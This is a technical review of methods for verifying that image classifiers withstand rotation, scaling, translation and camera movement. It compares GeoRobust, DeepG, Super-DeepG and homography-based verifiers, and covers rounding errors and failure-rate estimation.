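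Wang, Xu, Ruan and Huang also conclude that making a network deeper helps more than making it wider. ResNet101 has about twice as many layers as ResNet50, while WideResNet50 has the same number of layers as ResNet50 but more channels in them. Verified accuracy is 31.1% for ResNet50, 48.2% for ResNet101 and 40.0% for WideResNet50. Under attack, however, the accuracies of ResNet50, ResNet101 and ResNet152 are all within half a point of 54%, and WideResNet50's is almost five points lower. The apparent benefit of depth therefore comes from having fewer undecided images, which make up 23% of the total for ResNet50 but 6% for ResNet101.

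The 31.1% is doubtful. In the previous experiment, GeoRobust verified 46% of images on a ResNet50 with the same ranges. The other 17 verified accuracies are multiples of 0.2%, as expected with a sample of 500 images, but the printed figure of 31.12% is not. GeoRobust also averaged only 805 queries on this network, compared with about 1,280 on the two deeper ResNets and the wide one. The figure may be a misprint or come from a run with different settings. If it were 46%, ResNet101 would be only two points ahead and WideResNet50 six points behind. The accuracy under attack may come from the same run, so neither column is conclusive.

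Even with reliable figures, the benchmark could not isolate the effect of a network's size or shape, because Wang and colleagues took the networks from TIMM, a public collection of classifiers trained in different ways. The cleanest comparison is between two versions of Inception v3 that were trained differently. The version trained on images with harmful pixel changes reached a verified accuracy of 27.0%, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary version. It was also 1.4 points more accurate on untransformed images, so resistance to pixel changes seems to carry over little to rotation, scaling and translation.

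### Faster sound verifiers

Sound verifiers have become much faster too. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2023) presented one designed for graphics processors that was 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier geometric verifiers. It was fast enough to use in training networks to be verifiably robust.

According to Cohen and colleagues, this verifier, which they call FGV, is fast because it bounds each operation in the transformation formula separately. The resulting bounds on pixel values are loose, so FGV compensates by dividing the range into tiny intervals. FGV verified 63.2% of images for rotations of up to 10° on a CIFAR-10 network trained for it, using 100,000 intervals of 0.0002° each. On a network without such training, it verified only 23%, and making the intervals ten times smaller did not help.

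*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) instead tightens the pixel limits. It uses two connected segments on each side of a pixel's brightness curve, where DeepG uses one straight line, so the limits follow a curve with a single sharp bend more closely. As in DeepG, a correction makes the limits hold at every setting. For rotations of up to 10° on a small convolutional network, without dividing the range, the two-segment limits raised the verified share of 50 MNIST images from 20% to 48%.

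The gain was smaller once Batten and colleagues divided the range. On a CIFAR-10 network with combined rotation and shearing (slanting the image), DeepG had verified 54.2% of images. Batten and colleagues reached 65.0% using single lines but a stronger verifier for the network itself, and a second segment added only one percentage point. Each image took 205 seconds. All their networks were small, with at most six layers.

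Cohen and colleagues released Super-DeepG in April 2026. It keeps DeepG's single lines but replaces two slow steps with calculations that a graphics processor can do for many pixels and angles at once.

1. To fit a line below the sampled brightnesses, Super-DeepG uses a direct calculation instead of a linear programme. Cohen and colleagues prove that the best line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise one could raise it and bring it closer to all of them. For each sample, Super-DeepG therefore works out which slopes keep a line through that point at or below the other samples, and chooses the slope that gives the closest fit. It then keeps the best of these lines. In the earlier example of a pixel's brightness, the line 1.07 − 0.9φ touches the samples at 0.1 and 0.7 radians.
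2. To correct the line, DeepG splits one interval of angles at a time, which is hard to do in parallel because each split depends on the one before. Super-DeepG cuts the range into N equal pieces at the start and checks them all together. To match DeepG's precision, it needs

N ≥ Lw/(2ε)

where L limits how fast the gap between the line and the brightness can change, w is the width of the range and ε is the tolerance. For a range of 1° (0.017 radians), a limit of 29 per radian and a tolerance of 0.001, N is 247.

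The limits remain valid at every angle, so Super-DeepG is as sound as DeepG. For MNIST rotations of up to 30°, both verified 98% of images, but DeepG took 211 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.40, which is 526 times faster. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, both verified 65%, and DeepG took 2,390 seconds per image while Super-DeepG took 7.6. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on a 20-core CPU and Super-DeepG on a GPU.

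Super-DeepG's speed also makes it practical to divide the range into smaller intervals, which can help more than tighter limits. On the same MNIST task with intervals of 6°, Super-DeepG verified 86% of images, compared with 91% for Batten and colleagues' method. With intervals of 1°, it verified 98% and was still about 70 times faster than the 28.3 seconds per image that Batten and colleagues reported.

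Super-DeepG also works on TinyImageNet, a dataset of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. Cohen and colleagues tested 100 images on a network with no geometric training. The network classified 59% of the unrotated images correctly. Super-DeepG verified 18% for rotations of up to 5°, at 3.7 seconds per image, and 36% for scaling of up to 2%.

These networks are still far smaller than the ones GeoRobust can analyse. Another TinyImageNet network in Cohen and colleagues' tests has seven layers, while GeoRobust's benchmark includes a ResNet with 152 layers and uses images with 12 times as many pixels. So among these methods, the options for an ImageNet classifier are still TSS and search methods such as GeoRobust and H²V.

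Combining transformations would make sound verification even harder. Super-DeepG's formulas allow several settings, but Cohen and colleagues report results for only one type of transformation at a time. Checking the pixel limits requires dividing each setting's interval into N pieces, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of settings. With N = 247, rotation alone needs 247 checks per interval, while rotation, scaling and translation together, which have four settings, would need about 3.7 billion.

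## What a verified image says about a camera in use

If GeoRobust correctly verifies an image, the classifier withstands every rotation, scaling and translation in the range, but only of that one stored photograph. A camera in use takes new photographs, and even a second picture of the same scene differs because of sensor noise. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image contains 150,528 numbers, while GeoRobust varies only four settings, so a new photograph will almost never be an exact transformed copy of the stored one.

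Verified accuracy is evidence about new photographs only if the test images are a fair sample of what the camera will capture. Even then, it has a sampling error. GeoRobust's verified accuracy of 46% on ResNet50 apparently comes from about 100 images, which makes the error roughly ten percentage points either way.

### What the four settings leave out

GeoRobust's transformations do not change the viewpoint, the lighting or the focus, and they cannot move one object while the rest of the scene stays still.

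Wang and colleagues' printed formula leaves the sines unscaled, so it also distorts the range slightly when rotation and scaling vary together. A nominal rotation of 20° with a nominal scaling factor of 0.9 produces a true rotation of about 22.0° and a true factor of about 0.91. A true rotation of 20° with a true factor of 1.1 would need nominal settings of about 22.1° and 1.12, both outside the tested range. If the released code uses the printed formula, the combined ImageNet results do not cover every transformation in the stated range.

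Some camera movements match the four settings. Rolling the camera about its line of sight rotates the picture, and moving it straight towards a flat poster enlarges the poster evenly. Turning the camera left or right has a different effect.

### Moving the camera

Durand and colleagues verified networks against such movements using homographies, formulas that convert one view of a flat surface into another. The homography for a given movement is

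H = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K⁻¹

where K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, R is its rotation and t its change of position. The direction the surface faces is n, and d is its distance from the camera. If the camera turns without changing position, t is zero and the surface drops out of the formula, so the result holds for scenes of any shape. If the camera changes position, the scene has to be flat, like a road sign or a runway. In a scene with depth, near objects shift more than distant ones and may hide them.

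Suppose a camera with a focal length of 100 pixels turns sideways (yaws) by 5°. The centre of the picture moves by 8.7 pixels, while points 50 pixels to either side move by 11.4 and 10.5. Vertical lines become about 5% longer on the side where points move outwards and 4% shorter on the other. A rectangular sign therefore becomes a trapezium, which no combination of rotation, uniform scaling and shifting can produce.

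To verify a network, Durand and colleagues adapted Batten and colleagues' method for computing limits on each pixel, then passed the limits to VENUS, an existing verifier. The homography involves a division, and where the divisor reaches zero, the pixel's position can change infinitely fast, so no Lipschitz constant exists. For yaw, this happened only at angles of 72° or more, far outside the ranges they tested. The table gives the share of 100 images they verified on one network for each dataset.

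| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (tilting up or down), up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, up to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

GeoRobust covers roll, which is rotation in the image plane, but not pitch or yaw. Of the three, roll has by far the highest verified share on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Durand and colleagues suggest that this is partly because developers often train networks on rotated images. A good result for roll is therefore weak evidence about pitch and yaw.

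The verified share also falls quickly as the range grows. For yaw on MNIST it was 76% at 1°, 57% at 3°, 25% at 5° and zero at 10°. These angles are only nominal, because Durand and colleagues chose focal lengths that made the changes to each dataset's images look reasonable.

An unverified image doesn't mean that the network fails. The pixel limits may include pictures that no camera position would produce, or the verifier may run out of time. On a wider CIFAR-10 network, Durand and colleagues verified 6% of images for yaw, but 50 of the 100 cases timed out. On the network in the table, only one case timed out, so time was not the main obstacle there. The traffic-sign tests had 178 timeouts across the six movements (about 30% of cases). Fragility probably explains many of the other unverified cases, since earlier work had found such networks weak even against small pixel changes. Loose pixel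 limits may account for some of the decline at larger yaw angles. Dividing the range into smaller intervals might reverse part of that decline, as it did for Super-DeepG on MNIST rotations.

Durand and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect whether a runway is visible, which could help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. They reduced the images to 32 by 32 pixels to make verification feasible. The classifier was right on 594 of 656 test images, and its training had included rotations of up to 10° and changes of perspective. Yet when they selected images it had classified correctly, they verified only 16% for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°.

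The result for shifts is hard to attribute to the network alone. From 500 metres away, moving 10 cm sideways changes the direction to the runway by about 0.01°, which is far less than a pixel at this resolution. Durand and colleagues do not report how many of the unverified images timed out and how many had a real counterexample, so it is unknown how much of the result is due to the verifier.

### Filled corners and blended pixels

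When a camera turns, new scenery enters the picture. Software that simulates the turn from a stored image has to fill that area with something else, and the choice can affect the result. For yaw of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, Durand and colleagues verified 34% of images when they filled the area with black, and 42% when they repeated the edge pixels or reflected the image. At 5°, they verified 7% with black, 8% with repeated edge pixels and 9% with reflection. Reflection made no difference to the traffic-sign results.

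GeoRobust's printed formula sets points outside the stored image to zero. Some of the errors GeoRobust finds may therefore come from the artificial border this creates, and a real camera turned by the same angle might not cause them.

Interpolation also alters the image when it is shifted by half a pixel, because it averages neighbouring pixels and softens edges. A whole-pixel shift doesn't have this effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that this distortion may be why GeoRobust did slightly worse on translation than on other transformations. Enlarging a stored photograph adds no detail, although moving a camera closer does.

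### Detection and control

A classifier's correct answer usually stays the same when the picture moves, but a detector must report where an object is, so its correct answer moves with the object. A positive margin is therefore not enough to verify a detector, and someone has to decide how far the reported position may be off at each setting. Cohen and colleagues are working towards runway detection but tested Super-DeepG only on classifiers.

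When a neural network controls a machine from camera images, each action affects what the camera sees next. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) verified such networks on simulated machines in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*. One machine, Acrobot, has two linked arms. For example, the first arm's angle could be between 45° and 50° and the second's between 10° and 13°.

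1. Estornell and colleagues split the picture into its moving parts. The first arm rotates about a fixed point, while the second rotates and also travels with the end of the first. They use DeepG to compute pixel limits for each part, then combine these into limits on the whole picture.
2. They propagate the limits through the controller, which gives a range of possible actions.
3. They put this range into the machine's equations of motion to obtain a range of positions for the next moment, and repeat the process from there.

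The final range contains every position the machine can reach, but the range widens with each step, especially for Acrobot's second arm. Computing the image limits for Acrobot took 26 seconds with pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. The method also needs the equations of motion and an exact rule linking the machine's position to the picture, both of which a simulator supplies. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that a real machine would require further guarantees that the simulation matches reality.

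### Rounding in deployed networks

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round their calculations. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether this matters for robustness to pixel changes. Using a verifier that calculates exactly, Murray looked for pairs of images that contradicted its verdicts when the network ran in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Such pairs existed only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the distances researchers normally test on these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, the search found no contradiction for any ordinary test image.

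Murray then altered an MNIST network by adding a million to every value in its last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The verifier still declared 9,549 images robust, but Murray found contradictions for 24 of them. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced contradictions for 7.9% of the images declared robust. Rounding is therefore a small risk for normally trained networks, but a real one if an untrusted party supplies the weights.

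GeoRobust runs the actual network on each sample, so its results already include rounding. But a different chip or lower precision could change the network's outputs. With 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found contradictions at distances of up to about 0.009. Rounding can also make a network's output jump between almost identical inputs, so a deployed network does not strictly have the Lipschitz constant that GeoRobust's convergence theorem requires.

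Programming mistakes are another risk. In April 2026, Durand and colleagues corrected code for computing pixel limits. The code had left a positive term out of the Lipschitz constant, which can make a verifier unsound.

### Why geometric checks are still useful

Despite these gaps, geometric checks can find real weaknesses. A camera on a vehicle or drone will sometimes roll, so developers should know if a small rotation makes their classifier fail. They can look at the transformed pictures that fool it and add similar ones to the training data.

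Geometric checks also cover changes that pixel-noise tests miss, and a network can do well on pixel noise but still fail when the camera moves. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Durand and colleagues tested were less robust to pitch, yaw, and forward and vertical movement than to the pixel changes used in an earlier verification competition.

### From single images to a failure rate

A list of failures doesn't show how often they would occur in use. Xiaowei Huang, one of GeoRobust's creators, has worked on this problem with Xingyu Zhao and others. In Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, they divide all possible inputs into small cells and estimate two numbers for each: the probability pᵢ that an input in use falls into cell i, and the share fᵢ of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong. The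 probability of an error on the next input is then

p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₘfₘ

where m is the number of cells. The probabilities pᵢ form the operational profile, a description of how people will use the system.

Suppose 70% of a camera's pictures fall into cells with no errors, 25% into cells with a 1% error rate and 5% into cells with a 20% error rate. The overall failure rate is 0 + 0.0025 + 0.01, or 1.25%. If a verifier checked only whether each cell contained any error, the best upper limit on the failure rate would be 30%.

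For this reason, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues argue that the proportion of errors is more useful than a yes-or-no answer about the worst case. Random and worst-case error rates can differ widely. In Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the worst transformation in the grid caused almost twice as many errors as a random one.

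One could use GeoRobust's results in this calculation by treating each input as a stored image with a random transformation applied. For a correctly verified image, the share of harmful transformations is zero. For any other image, one could estimate the share by sampling transformations at the frequencies expected in use. This would give a failure rate for transformed copies of the stored images, but it would not cover new scenes, lighting or other changes that GeoRobust does not model.

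The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- The data have to reflect actual use. Zhao and colleagues note that this may not hold, because developers usually collect similar numbers of examples for each class, however rare it is in practice.
- Every input in a cell must have the same correct answer. Zhao and colleagues justify this by the distance between images of different classes in standard datasets. That argument applies to small pixel changes, and would need separate support for large rotations.
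- If a cell contains no data, they take its correct answer from a vote among the classifier's own predictions, assuming that it does better than chance there. Where the classifier is consistently wrong, this would count its errors as correct answers.
- Their usual statistical model treats successive inputs as independent. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so one error is likely to bring several more. An average of one error per thousand frames could mean a few isolated mistakes or one long failure.

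The number of cells is another obstacle. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the method on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, and splitting the range of each one just in half would produce 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ cells.

Dong and colleagues extended the method to make it more practical and tested it on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. They start from an acceptable level of risk for the whole vehicle, such as one no higher than a human operator's. They then use fault-tree analysis, which traces an accident back to the component failures that could cause it, to work out how low the classifier's failure rate must be.
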